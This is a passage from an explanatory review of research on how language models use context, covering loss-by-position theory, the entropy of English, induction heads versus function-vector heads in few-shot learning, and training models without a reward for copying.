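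Their transformer learned to do this, and its loss fell with position. The loss at individual positions, plotted over training, also showed the bump that Olsson and colleagues had found at the phase change. Riechers and colleagues conclude that induction heads are useful because the training data are a mixture. Predicting "Dursley" after "Mr." because of an earlier "Mr. Dursley" only helps if other texts would have continued differently.

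They then trained a gated recurrent unit, which has no attention heads and so can't form induction heads, on the same sequences. Its training curves differed in some details from the transformer's, but they also showed signs of an abrupt change, and its final loss was nearly the same as the transformer's at every position. A bump in the loss curve is therefore not a reliable sign of induction heads, though Olsson and colleagues had other evidence connecting the two in their transformers.

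This supports the claim that the fall in loss does not depend on the architecture, at least where both networks can come close to the floor. The networks had only a few small layers, training lasted 1,000 steps, and the sequence contained one fact to discover. At late positions in real text, Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs were further above the floor than their transformers.

### Many coins

With two coins, the remaining uncertainty soon vanishes. To study many possible sources, Riechers and colleagues used N coins whose probabilities of heads are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. For N = 3, these are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They trained a five-layer transformer on sequences from these coins and compared it with the exact solution.

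For a small N, the excess loss, meaning the loss above its eventual value, shrinks exponentially, because the predictor can rule out all the coins but one. With a very large N there is always another coin with nearly the same bias. The predictor can only refine its estimate, and the excess loss after ℓ flips approaches

1 / (2ℓ)

The formula follows from how estimates improve. After ℓ flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the squared error of the estimated probability averages about p(1 − p)/ℓ. A small error d in the estimate raises the loss by about d²/(2p(1 − p)). Substituting the average squared error for d² cancels p, so the excess loss averages about 1/(2ℓ) for every coin. The transformer's excess loss followed this formula, a power law like the one that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported for real text.

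One unknown coin bias adds about 0.01 nats to the loss at position 50 and 0.001 at position 500, so the token-loss difference would be about 0.009. The transformers that Olsson and colleagues trained on real text reached 0.4. The contributions of independent unknowns add up, so it would take roughly forty of this kind to produce 0.4. The comparison is crude, since words are not coin flips, but it suggests that a document contains many unknowns for a reader to infer.

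On the fair coin, which is one of the N coins, loss rises before it falls. A model that has never seen any of this coin's flips correctly starts at 0.693 nats, but after one head it gives heads a higher probability than tails. In the limit of very many coins, the average loss on a fair coin rises to 0.752 on the second flip and 0.765 on the third, then declines slowly towards 0.693. The derivation allows this because it concerns the average over all the sources in the training data. On any one source, loss can rise with context even for an ideal predictor, and how it changes depends on what other sources the model was trained on.

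### Data unlike the training data

Riechers and colleagues say that their theory covers only sequences from the model's training distribution. For any other data, they can prove only that loss can't go below the conditional entropy of those data. Training on one process determines a perfect model's behaviour only on contexts that the process can produce.

Even when the contexts are familiar, loss can rise across the context if the source is new. Suppose the ideal predictor for the two coins with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 is tested on a fair coin, which was not in its training data. Its average loss is 0.693 nats on the first flip and 0.957 on the second. In a long sequence, heads or tails will nearly always be ahead by several flips, so the predictor wrongly assigns almost all its probability to one of its two coins, and its average loss tends to 1.204 nats.

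The limit matters for induction heads because they also continue repeated strings of random tokens, which hardly ever occur in ordinary text. A theory about the training distribution explains why a model should continue "Mr." with "Dursley", but not why the same head continues a repeated string of nonsense. Riechers and colleagues point to induction heads as a sign that models generalise beyond their training data, and leave the matter to future work.

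### English text at 10,000 characters

Researchers know the lowest average loss a predictor can reach on coin flips and toy grammars. Nobody knows it for English, but a good language model's loss gives an upper bound. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the conditional entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a text, and he thought his results suggested that it levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the exercise on much longer texts, with language models in place of people.

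They used four models: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a model with 1.7 billion weights that they trained themselves. The main texts were 30,000 strings from C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages. They removed a random number of characters, from 0 to 100, from the start of each page and kept the next 4,096 tokens (2,048 for their own model), leaving out pages that were too short. Because each model divides text into tokens differently, they measured context in characters. At 4.7 or 4.8 characters per token, the longest strings are nearly 20,000 characters.

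None of the four curves levelled off, and beyond 1,000 characters three of them agreed almost perfectly. Loss kept falling slowly up to contexts of about 10,000 characters, well past position 500, which is at roughly 2,400 characters. OLMo's loss on English Wikipedia also kept falling. Poetry was harder to predict throughout, and its loss seemed to level off, though the poetry strings were only 2,048 tokens long.

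As the context grows, the models predict a rising share of tokens with near certainty, and their uncertainty about the remaining tokens declines slightly. The two changes contribute about equally to the fall in average loss, which does not distinguish between them. Scheibner and colleagues also tracked their own model's loss during training. It settled quickly at short context lengths but improved much more slowly at long ones. That agrees with the derivation, since a model needs time to approach the floor when the relevant information is far away.

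A falling upper bound does not strictly prove that the conditional entropy falls, because the models' loss could be further above the entropy at short contexts. The models did disagree a good deal below 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues therefore looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance and calculated the mutual information, or how much one character tells you about the other. In C4 it declined roughly as the distance to the power −0.12. It was tiny but still measurable at thousands of characters, so characters that far apart do carry some information about each other.

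Scheibner and colleagues consider two explanations for the continuing fall. Characters may depend directly on others thousands of places back. Or the whole text may share some hidden property, such as its subject, which a reader estimates more and more precisely, as with the coins. They see a difficulty with the second explanation, because the loss should stop falling once the reader knows the hidden property. They find no plateau, so whatever randomness remains must be less than half a bit per character.

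### Inferring a document's grammar

De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, develops the second explanation into a formula and fits it to Scheibner and colleagues' curves. He studies languages generated by random grammars, whose rules combine hidden symbols into sentences. He treats each document as having its own version of a common grammar, with some rules switched on and others off. The first time a document uses a rule, the reader learns that the rule is on and gains one bit (ln 2 nats) of information.

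Let p(K) be the number of different rules that a document has used after K tokens. The loss from not knowing the document's grammar is then

excess loss after K tokens ≈ ln 2 · [p(K+1) − p(K)]

The bracket is the average number of new rules the next token introduces. Early in a document, new rules appear often. Later, most sentences reuse old rules, but new ones keep appearing at a declining rate, as new words do in a long book. In De Giuli's theory, p(K) grows approximately as K^a with a below 1, so the excess loss falls approximately as K^(a−1).

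This explains how the loss can fall more slowly than in the coin mixture, where a reader estimates a single number and the excess loss falls as 1/ℓ. De Giuli's fit for OLMo on C4 gives a = 0.363, so doubling the context leaves about 64% of the excess loss, compared with 50% for the coins. The fit for OLMo on Wikipedia gives a = 0.09, so the excess loss falls at a rate much closer to that of the coins.

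The fitted curves follow the data over several orders of magnitude of context length, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism. De Giuli read the data points off the published graphs by hand, fitted three parameters per curve, and adjusted some of the fits manually. For Llama and Qwen, the measured loss keeps falling over the last fivefold increase in context, while the fitted curve flattens. The fits also imply a grammar with 53 to 139 hidden symbols, whereas De Giuli's analysis of word frequencies in real languages suggests about 10,000. He can reconcile the two by assuming that a reader learns a twentieth of a bit from each new rule, and the curves then fit equally well. The data therefore don't determine how much a reader learns from each rule.

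The fits also imply a floor of 0.72 bits per character for OLMo on C4, above the half bit that Scheibner and colleagues give as the maximum the explanation allows. The disagreement is about extrapolation: De Giuli's formula levels off beyond the range of the data, and Scheibner and colleagues doubt that the loss does. Longer texts would be needed to settle whether it does.

### Whether text is stationary

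This argument assumes stationarity, which real documents may not have. For example, a news article opens with a summary and moves on to detail, and a scientific paper ends with references.

One can test this with a predictor that sees only a few words back. A long context doesn't help such a predictor, so on stationary text its loss would be constant after the first few words. Genzel and Charniak (2002), in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, found that it rises over the course of an article. They measured the entropy of each sentence without the sentences before it, and grouped the results by the sentence's position in its article. They used a model that predicts each word from the words just before it, a parser that also takes account of syntax, and an estimate based on how many of a sentence's opening words already occur in sequence in a separate body of text. With all three, later sentences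 were harder to predict. The exception was the second sentence in the *Wall Street Journal* under the third method, partly because 1.5% of second sentences begin with a stock phrase about undisclosed terms.

Part of the rise comes from vocabulary, because later sentences use more words that are unusual in general but have already occurred in the article. When Genzel and Charniak let their model favour words from earlier sentences, its predictions improved a great deal for nouns and slightly for verbs. Determiners and prepositions also became harder to predict in later sentences, but favouring earlier words did not help with them. These words appear throughout an article, so writers must be using them in less predictable ways.

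Genzel and Charniak had expected words to become harder to predict in isolation as a text goes on. They proposed that people write so as to convey information at a constant rate, so a reader who knows all the preceding text would find later words as hard to predict, on average, as earlier ones. Because the context helps more as it grows, the later words must be harder in isolation. If their proposal is right, an ideal predictor would have a token-loss difference of zero, even though it drew more and more help from the context.

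They couldn't test the constant rate directly, because no model in 2002 could use a long context well. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, tested it with GPT-2, in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, on the first 500 words of news articles. The articles came from the *New York Times*, English news published after GPT-2's training, and an Arabic newspaper, for which they used an Arabic version of the model. In all three collections, a model that predicts each word from the two before it did worse as the articles went on, which confirms the earlier result on much more text.

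GPT-2's loss dropped sharply at the beginning of the articles. After that the collections differed:

- In the *New York Times* it continued to decline, levelling off gradually.
- In the newer English articles it rose sharply and then stayed roughly constant.
- In the Arabic newspaper it rose slowly before declining again.

A statistical test for a steady trend over the 500 words found a decline in twelve of the thirteen combinations of neural model and collection, though two of the declines were not significant. The thirteenth combination showed a rise. Verma and colleagues give the test little weight because its result depends on where one cuts the articles off.

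Including a headline or fine-tuning the model (training it further on the same kind of article) also changes the early part of the curve. Either can therefore change a token-loss difference without any change in how the model uses a long context. For the newer English articles, Verma and colleagues traced the early rise in loss to the headline, which they had put at the top of each text. The headline makes the first words of the article easier to predict but hardly helps after 100 words. Fine-tuning lowered the loss most at the beginning, probably because a model without it has to infer from the text that it is news.

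In the news articles, later text is harder to predict in isolation, so a curve of loss by position understates how much the context helps. For other kinds of text, the curve may overstate it. The C4 strings of Scheibner and colleagues all start within 100 characters of the beginning of a page, so context length increases with position in the document, and a long web page might well become more repetitive towards its end. This is less of a problem for their Wikipedia strings, where the loss also fell, because they divided long articles into several strings, many of which start in the middle.

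### Keeping the target token fixed

The problem disappears if one compares predictions of the same token. Let L(j, c) be the average loss on the token at position j when the model sees only the c tokens before it. The token-loss difference then splits into two parts:

L(50, 49) − L(500, 499) = [L(50, 49) − L(500, 49)] + [L(500, 49) − L(500, 499)]

The first bracket compares different tokens with the same amount of context, and is zero if the text is stationary. The second compares the same tokens with different amounts of context. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats at position 50 and 2.6 at position 500, but would be 3.1 at position 500 with only 49 tokens of context. The loss falls by 0.4 nats between the two positions, while the additional context lowers the loss at position 500 by 0.5.

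The second bracket also has stronger theoretical support. The derivation's inequality comparing a predictor with and without one earlier token holds for any text. Only the next step, which moves the tokens one place along, requires stationarity. So for an ideal predictor, more context never raises the average loss on a fixed set of tokens, however much documents change from beginning to end.

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) tested LSTMs on only the most recent n tokens before each target, raising n from 5 to 1,000. Context beyond the most recent 150 tokens on one collection of text, and 250 on the other, improved perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by only 1%. That is a reduction in loss of about 0.01 nats, so nearly all the benefit of context for these models came from the most recent couple of hundred tokens.

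*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) did the same with GPT-2 and GPT-J, a larger open model, on eight English documents totalling 20,672 tokens. Here too, most of the gain came from relatively short contexts, between 8 and 256 tokens. For GPT-J, the loss on most parts of speech settled after 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but their loss fell below that of common nouns at 162 tokens and kept falling after that.

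A researcher can instead keep the ordinary loss-by-position curve and make the data stationary. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) uses long texts that have been "rolled", meaning each sequence is shifted by a random amount so that its beginning can land at any position. The tokens at positions 90 and 100 are then equally hard to predict on average from the same number of preceding tokens, so a lower loss at position 100 means the ten additional tokens of context helped. If the loss is the same, either those tokens contain nothing useful or the model can't use what they contain.

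## The case that few-shot learning is a different ability

Yin and Steinhardt argue that researchers should not call the token-loss difference in-context learning, because it does not measure few-shot learning. They tested 12 language models and found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shown by the examples in a prompt. The token-loss difference depends more on induction heads, except in the smallest models. In their view, researchers credited induction heads with few-shot learning partly because they treated the two measures as one.

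### Function vectors

Suppose a prompt lists "hot: cold", "tall: short" and "early: late", and ends with "full:". To continue with "empty", a model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give the opposite. Matching and copying earlier tokens isn't enough, because neither "full" nor "empty" appears in the examples.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) traced this ability to a small number of attention heads that carry a description of the task to the end of the prompt. The sum of their outputs is called the function vector. Inserting a vector from antonym prompts into an unrelated context made the model produce antonyms, and a vector from English–Spanish prompts made it translate.

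Researchers find these heads by patching, which means overwriting a head's output in one run of the model with its output from another. The procedure for a single head has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts for a task. Record the head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might come with "late". The prompts keep their format but no longer show the task.
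3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts and record the probability that it gives to the correct answer.
4. Run it again with this head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record the probability again.

The head's function-vector score is the average increase in probability from step 3 to step 4. If ā(t) is the head's average output on task t, s is a shuffled prompt and y is the correct answer, then

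score = average over tasks and prompts of [P(y | s, with output ā(t)) − P(y | s)]

A head scores high only if its output alone supplies some of the information that the shuffling destroyed. The function vector for task t is the sum of ā(t) over the highest-scoring heads.

Yin and Steinhardt checked that such vectors work in the models they studied. They summed the outputs of the top 2% of heads and added the result to the model's internal representation a third of the way through its layers, while the model read prompts with shuffled answers. Over 40 tasks with 1,000 new examples each, this restored most of the accuracy the models had with correct examples, except in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. They suspect its heads are too narrow, since each works with vectors of 80 numbers, compared with 128 in other models of similar size.

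### The ablation experiments

The 12 models range from 70 million to 7 billion weights. Seven belong to the Pythia family, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training, and the others are Llama 2 7B and four sizes of GPT-2. Yin and Steinhardt computed a function-vector score for every head in every model, along with an induction score measured on repeated random tokens.

They then disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads at a time, choosing those with the highest scores of one kind, and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many inputs. This removes the head's information about the particular prompt but still gives later layers a typical signal. Olsson and colleagues instead set the output to zero, which may give later layers an input unlike any in training. The resulting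 errors could make the head look more important than it is.

Disabling many heads together also makes it harder for the remaining heads to compensate, as they could in the earlier tests of single heads. Olsson and colleagues had themselves warned that the effect of removing several heads together is not the sum of the effects of removing each one.

Yin and Steinhardt measured the damage by accuracy on the 19 few-shot tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and by the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and other text.

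The two scores are correlated, so some heads rank high on both, which complicates any simple ablation. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and 5 of its top 20 induction heads are also among its top 20 function-vector heads. Disabling the 20 induction heads also removes a quarter of the leading function-vector heads. If few-shot accuracy then falls, it is unclear which function the model needed.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran two more versions. In one, they disabled induction heads but spared those with high function-vector scores. In the other, they disabled function-vector heads but spared those with high induction scores.

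### Two measures, two kinds of head

Disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, and the gap was widest in the larger models. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while leaving function-vector heads intact lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did. In smaller models, both kinds of head contributed noticeably.

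The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million weights, disabling induction heads lowered it more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as the models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million weights, disabling either kind of head didn't change it much.

If the two measures tracked a single ability, the ablation that did more harm to one should also do more harm to the other. The reversal is strong evidence that they are not interchangeable. A low correlation between them would be weaker evidence, because noise in either measure could produce it.

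The experiment is less clear evidence that function-vector heads are important, because the two scores measure different things. The induction score describes what a head attends to in random text, while the function-vector score measures how much a head's output improves the answers to few-shot prompts. Disabling heads that were chosen because they help with few-shot prompts would be expected to lower few-shot accuracy. The finding that large models hardly need the remaining induction heads for these tasks is more informative.

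The token-loss difference can also hide the damage from disabling a head. If a head lowers the loss equally at positions 50 and 500, disabling it doesn't change the difference. The small effect of function-vector heads on this measure therefore doesn't mean that they matter little for predicting ordinary text. Kapl and colleagues found that disabling them raised the loss at both early and late positions.

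Function-vector heads become more important as models grow, but their scores showed no clear trend with size, and induction scores were similar at all sizes. Function-vector scores were very low in the smallest Pythia model, which may be too small to form such heads, and in Llama 2, for which Yin and Steinhardt have no firm explanation. So scores roughly indicate which heads matter within a model, but they are a poor measure of how much the model depends on those heads.

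### Which heads form first

Induction heads appear before function-vector heads during training, which suggests that the two are connected. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their average score rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their average score kept rising slowly until the end of training.

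Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, and then kept improving gradually. Function-vector heads appeared much later, so they can't explain the start of the rise. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may account for the initial gain and function-vector heads for the later ones.

Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started as induction heads. Their induction scores were at first comparable to those of the specialised induction heads, then fell while their function-vector scores rose. No head went the other way. Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations:

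- **Induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads.** The model first acquires a simple copying mechanism and later converts some of its heads to a more effective one. This fits the one-way change and the harmlessness of removing the remaining induction heads. It doesn't explain the function-vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training.
- **Function-vector heads combine induction with something else.** The induction score of such a head falls because its attention also serves other purposes, although it still performs induction. This would explain why the scores are correlated. But heads that have only the function-vector property should then matter less, and disabling them does a lot of damage to few-shot accuracy.

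They lean towards the first and call it a conjecture. Eight snapshots can show the order of events but give little evidence about what causes what. A direct test would be to prevent a model from forming induction heads, for example by training it without copying, and then check whether function-vector heads still appear.

The abstract in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning is reworded but has the same claims. In it, Yin and Steinhardt report that few-shot learning is "driven primarily" by function-vector heads, especially in larger models, and they still present the role of induction heads in the development of those heads as speculation.

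### Evidence that induction heads are essential

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached a very different conclusion about few-shot learning. They studied Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. Both models are larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

They ranked the heads by the same kind of induction test, using strings of 50 random tokens repeated four times. They then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads, about 10 or 31 in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers, so that the layers alone could not explain a difference in damage.

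Their first set of tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In the repetition task, the prompt labels strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random strings as "Bar", and the model has to label a new string. In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The pair in the question never appears in the examples, so the model can't just copy its label. With no examples, both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

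The table shows accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt.

| Model and task | All heads intact | 1% induction heads disabled | 1% random heads disabled | 3% induction heads disabled | 3% random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
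| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Disabling about 30 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads reduced it to guessing on the repetition task. InternLM2-20B was more robust with two labels. With four labels and 20 examples, disabling 3% of its induction heads cut its accuracy on word pairs from 77.3% to 41.3%. Disabling random heads instead left its accuracy at 73.1%.

Crosbie and Shutova also used standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. In Llama-3-8B, disabling 1% of induction heads removed 63.8% of the benefit on a task about whether a sentence is subjective, while disabling random heads removed 11.8%. On film reviews, disabling the induction heads removed 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. For this model, hate-speech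 detection was the only task where induction heads did not clearly matter more than random ones.

In a further experiment, they left the heads in place but blocked part of their attention, so that a token could no longer attend to tokens that had directly followed earlier tokens of the same category. On the word-pair task, for example, a fruit could not attend to words that had followed earlier fruits, and the colon before an answer could not attend to the earlier labels. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads hurt performance about as much as disabling the heads completely. In InternLM2-20B, it generally hurt performance more.

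### Whether overlapping heads explain the disagreement

Yin and Steinhardt reply that this kind of evidence doesn't account for overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by their induction behaviour alone, so the heads they disabled may have included function-vector heads. If so, disabling them would lower few-shot accuracy even if induction contributed nothing to it. Yin and Steinhardt showed that this can happen, since most of the effect in their larger models disappeared when they left the function-vector heads intact.

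The blocking experiment probably doesn't answer this, even though it targets the induction pattern and not the whole head. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* that function-vector heads attend mainly to the last item of each example. In these prompts the last item is the label, and labels are among the tokens that Crosbie and Shutova blocked, so the experiment would probably disrupt a function-vector head as well as an induction head.

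Overlap may not explain the whole disagreement, because the tasks also differ. With "Foo" and "Bar" as labels, the answer always appears in the prompt, and the model's last step is to choose one of the labels it has read. Researchers call such tasks extractive. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks are abstractive, meaning the answer does not appear in the prompt, as when a model translates a word that is not among the examples. Copying heads should be more useful for extractive tasks.

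Separating the two explanations would require repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments on Llama-3-8B without disabling its function-vector heads, which neither paper does. Crosbie and Shutova also say that disabling one part of a model can't show whether it is the only part that matters. Function-vector heads could therefore also play a large role, consistent with their results, while Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that induction heads play at most a small role on the tasks they used.

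### Replication in newer models

In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison, again sparing overlapping heads, on three models of around 3 billion weights, two of which reuse layers. In all three, disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while disabling induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. They also found that function-vector heads formed later in training than induction heads.

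Kapl and colleagues computed the function-vector scores on 29 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, so the heads they selected proved important for tasks not used to select them. This partly answers the concern that the score has the result built into it. However, the 19 tasks also used few-shot prompts in a similar format, and the researchers trained each model only once.

In the 3-billion-weight models, few-shot performance also improved during training while the token-loss difference declined. The difference declined because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones. Someone who watched only the token-loss difference might have concluded that the models were getting worse at learning from context.

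When Kapl and colleagues disabled larger shares of induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the two models that reuse layers than in the ordinary one, even when they left the function-vector heads intact. The replication therefore does not show that induction heads are irrelevant to few-shot performance. How much a model needs them seems to depend on its design as well as its size.

### What function-vector heads compute

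The separation between the two kinds of head holds in a much larger model, though it may be less fundamental than their names suggest. Yang and colleagues tested Llama3-70B on two rules. Under the ABA rule, the third token of each group repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. Each prompt contained two complete groups of arbitrary tokens and an unfinished third group with new tokens, and the model completed 95% of the prompts correctly. An ordinary induction head would be misleading here, because it would copy a token from an earlier group.

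They found heads that predict the role of the next token, such as "the first one again", and separate heads in later layers that fetch the token with that role. They call the first group symbolic induction heads, because these heads continue a pattern of roles, while ordinary induction heads continue a pattern of tokens. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the function-vector score and only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score.

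This supports Yin and Steinhardt's claim that different heads do the two jobs. It also gives some support to Olsson and colleagues' idea that a model can apply the same rule to more abstract representations, since the function-vector heads seem to perform a kind of induction. But Olsson and colleagues' three abstract heads all passed the random-token test, whereas the symbolic heads mostly do not. Yang and colleagues computed both scores on the same two closely related rules, so the correlation of 0.82 may not hold for tasks such as translation.

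*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested the idea by intervening in the smaller model Gemma 2-2B. With no examples in the prompt, the model completed the ABA pattern correctly 1% of the time and the ABB pattern 11% of the time. Adding the function vector for the rule raised these figures to 86% and 89%. Adding a random vector of the same length gave 0.5% accuracy, so the improvement came from the content of the function vector.

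The researchers then disabled the heads that fetch the token, and accuracy with the function vector fell to 13% for ABA and 29% for ABB. The vector can specify which rule applies, but the model still has to retrieve the right token from the prompt. Some few-shot tasks therefore need both a representation of the task and a form of copying, and ranking head types by importance may not show how they work together.

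Two other findings suggest that a division into induction heads and function-vector heads is too simple:

- *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, so that the model has to infer an extra "+1" from the examples. The heads that supply the "+1" did not overlap with the function-vector heads.
- *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive they were to the examples' labels. Some of these heads worked against the correct answer. If a group of disabled heads includes both kinds, the measured damage understates how much the helpful ones contribute.

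### What the name should cover

The experiments are relevant to the choice of name but can't settle it. Lampinen and colleagues defend a broad definition that doesn't require a single mechanism. They expected different uses of context to share some parts of a model but not others, which is roughly what Yin and Steinhardt found. Under this definition, the two measures cover different parts of in-context learning.

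Yin and Steinhardt have a stronger case against treating the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy as interchangeable measures. A change in training that strengthened a large model's induction heads could raise the token-loss difference without changing few-shot accuracy. If a researcher reported the higher token-loss difference as "better in-context learning", most readers would expect few-shot accuracy to have improved too. Crosbie and Shutova, who disagree with Yin and Steinhardt about induction heads, also measure accuracy on tasks directly and describe Olsson and colleagues' score as a heuristic.

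Kapl and colleagues keep the old name for the score but report it and few-shot performance as separate measurements. This avoids the mistaken inference as long as readers notice the distinction. The name "token-loss difference" avoids it even if they don't, because it describes the subtraction without implying anything about the underlying ability.

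## How much of the fall comes from copying repeated text

A text can repeat itself more as it goes on, and that alone can produce a token-loss difference. Suppose a model's loss is 1.0 nat on every token that repeats an earlier part of the text and 3.0 nats on every new token, at any position. Suppose also that repeats make up 10% of the tokens at position 50 and 40% at position 500. The average losses are then

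L(50) = 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.8

L(500) = 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.2

The token-loss difference is 0.6 nats, even though neither kind of token became easier to predict. These numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic because later tokens have more earlier text to match.

More generally, let r(j) be the share of repeats at position j, R(j) the average loss on repeats and N(j) the average loss on new tokens. The token-loss difference is the sum of three contributions:

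- the growing share of repeats: [r(500) − r(50)] · [N(50) − R(50)]
- better prediction of repeats: r(500) · [R(50) − R(500)]
- better prediction of new tokens: [1 − r(500)] · [N(50) − N(500)]

In the example, the growing share of repeats contributes 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 nats and the other two contribute nothing.

The fall in the example still depends on the model's use of context. A model that couldn't copy would also have a loss of about 3.0 on repeats, so its token-loss difference would be about zero. The example doesn't settle whether copying is itself a kind of learning, but it shows that copying alone can produce a large difference.

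### Training without a reward for copying

For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion weights each, one of them without any reward for copying. They call this method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained both models on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, using the Pythia models' training settings.

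The HAPAX model's training loss left out every token that an induction head could have predicted. A token was left out if it and the token just before it had occurred together earlier in the context. When "The Dursleys" appears a second time, for example, the first of its four tokens usually still counts toward the loss, but the other three do not. This rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. The model still received those tokens as context, but the loss did not train it to predict them.

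To test whether leaving out a third of the tokens would harm a model whichever tokens they were, the researchers trained a control model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens left out at random. It continued a repeated string of random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model's low accuracy was therefore due to which tokens were left out, not how many.

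Şahin and colleagues had also tried and failed to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalised the heads' usual attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of each induction head that formed in a 160-million-parameter model, it ended up with three times as many induction heads as an ordinary one. Copying lowers the loss on ordinary text so much that a model tends to learn some way to do it.

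### What happened to copying and few-shot learning

HAPAX weakened copying but did not eliminate it. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random strings was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads scored above 80% on the test for induction heads, and they formed abruptly. Only one head in the HAPAX model ever scored that high, and its score rose gradually.

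Of the ten HAPAX heads that scored highest on this test, six lowered the probability of the token to be copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. This is because the masking rule counts a token towards the HAPAX loss only if it has not followed the current token earlier in the context. Wherever the loss counts, the earlier continuation is therefore wrong, and the best strategy is to rule it out. So training rewarded the HAPAX model for avoiding repetition, as well as removing the reward for copying.

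At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's loss over all tokens in held-out text was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. If the two models did equally well on new tokens, and repeats made up 31.7% of the text, the HAPAX model's loss on repeats was about 3.4 nats higher than the ordinary model's.

The HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary model on all but one of the extractive few-shot tasks where the difference was statistically significant. On a task that required picking the first of three words, its accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

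Şahin and colleagues got a different result on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. The HAPAX model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was significant, and the average accuracies were similar. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can copy it. The researchers therefore also tested prompts whose examples never had the same answer as the question, and the HAPAX model did better on 26 of 28 tasks.

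The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary model, standard prompts | HAPAX model, standard prompts | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters, such as capitalising (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings, such as plurals (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts, such as capital cities (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
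| Translating single words into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering questions about longer passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Standard prompts favour a model that copies answers from the examples, while prompts whose examples exclude the correct answer favour a model that avoids copying, as HAPAX training encourages. On sentiment classification with the answer excluded, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 36.8% and the ordinary model's was 2.7%. This task has few possible labels, so a model could do fairly well just by avoiding the ones in the examples.

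Translation and word-form tasks make the fairest comparison, because their answers seldom recur and the two kinds of prompt give almost the same results. Eight of these tasks showed a significant difference between the models, and the HAPAX model did better on all eight. Its advantage on translation means little in practice, since both models got most of the words wrong.

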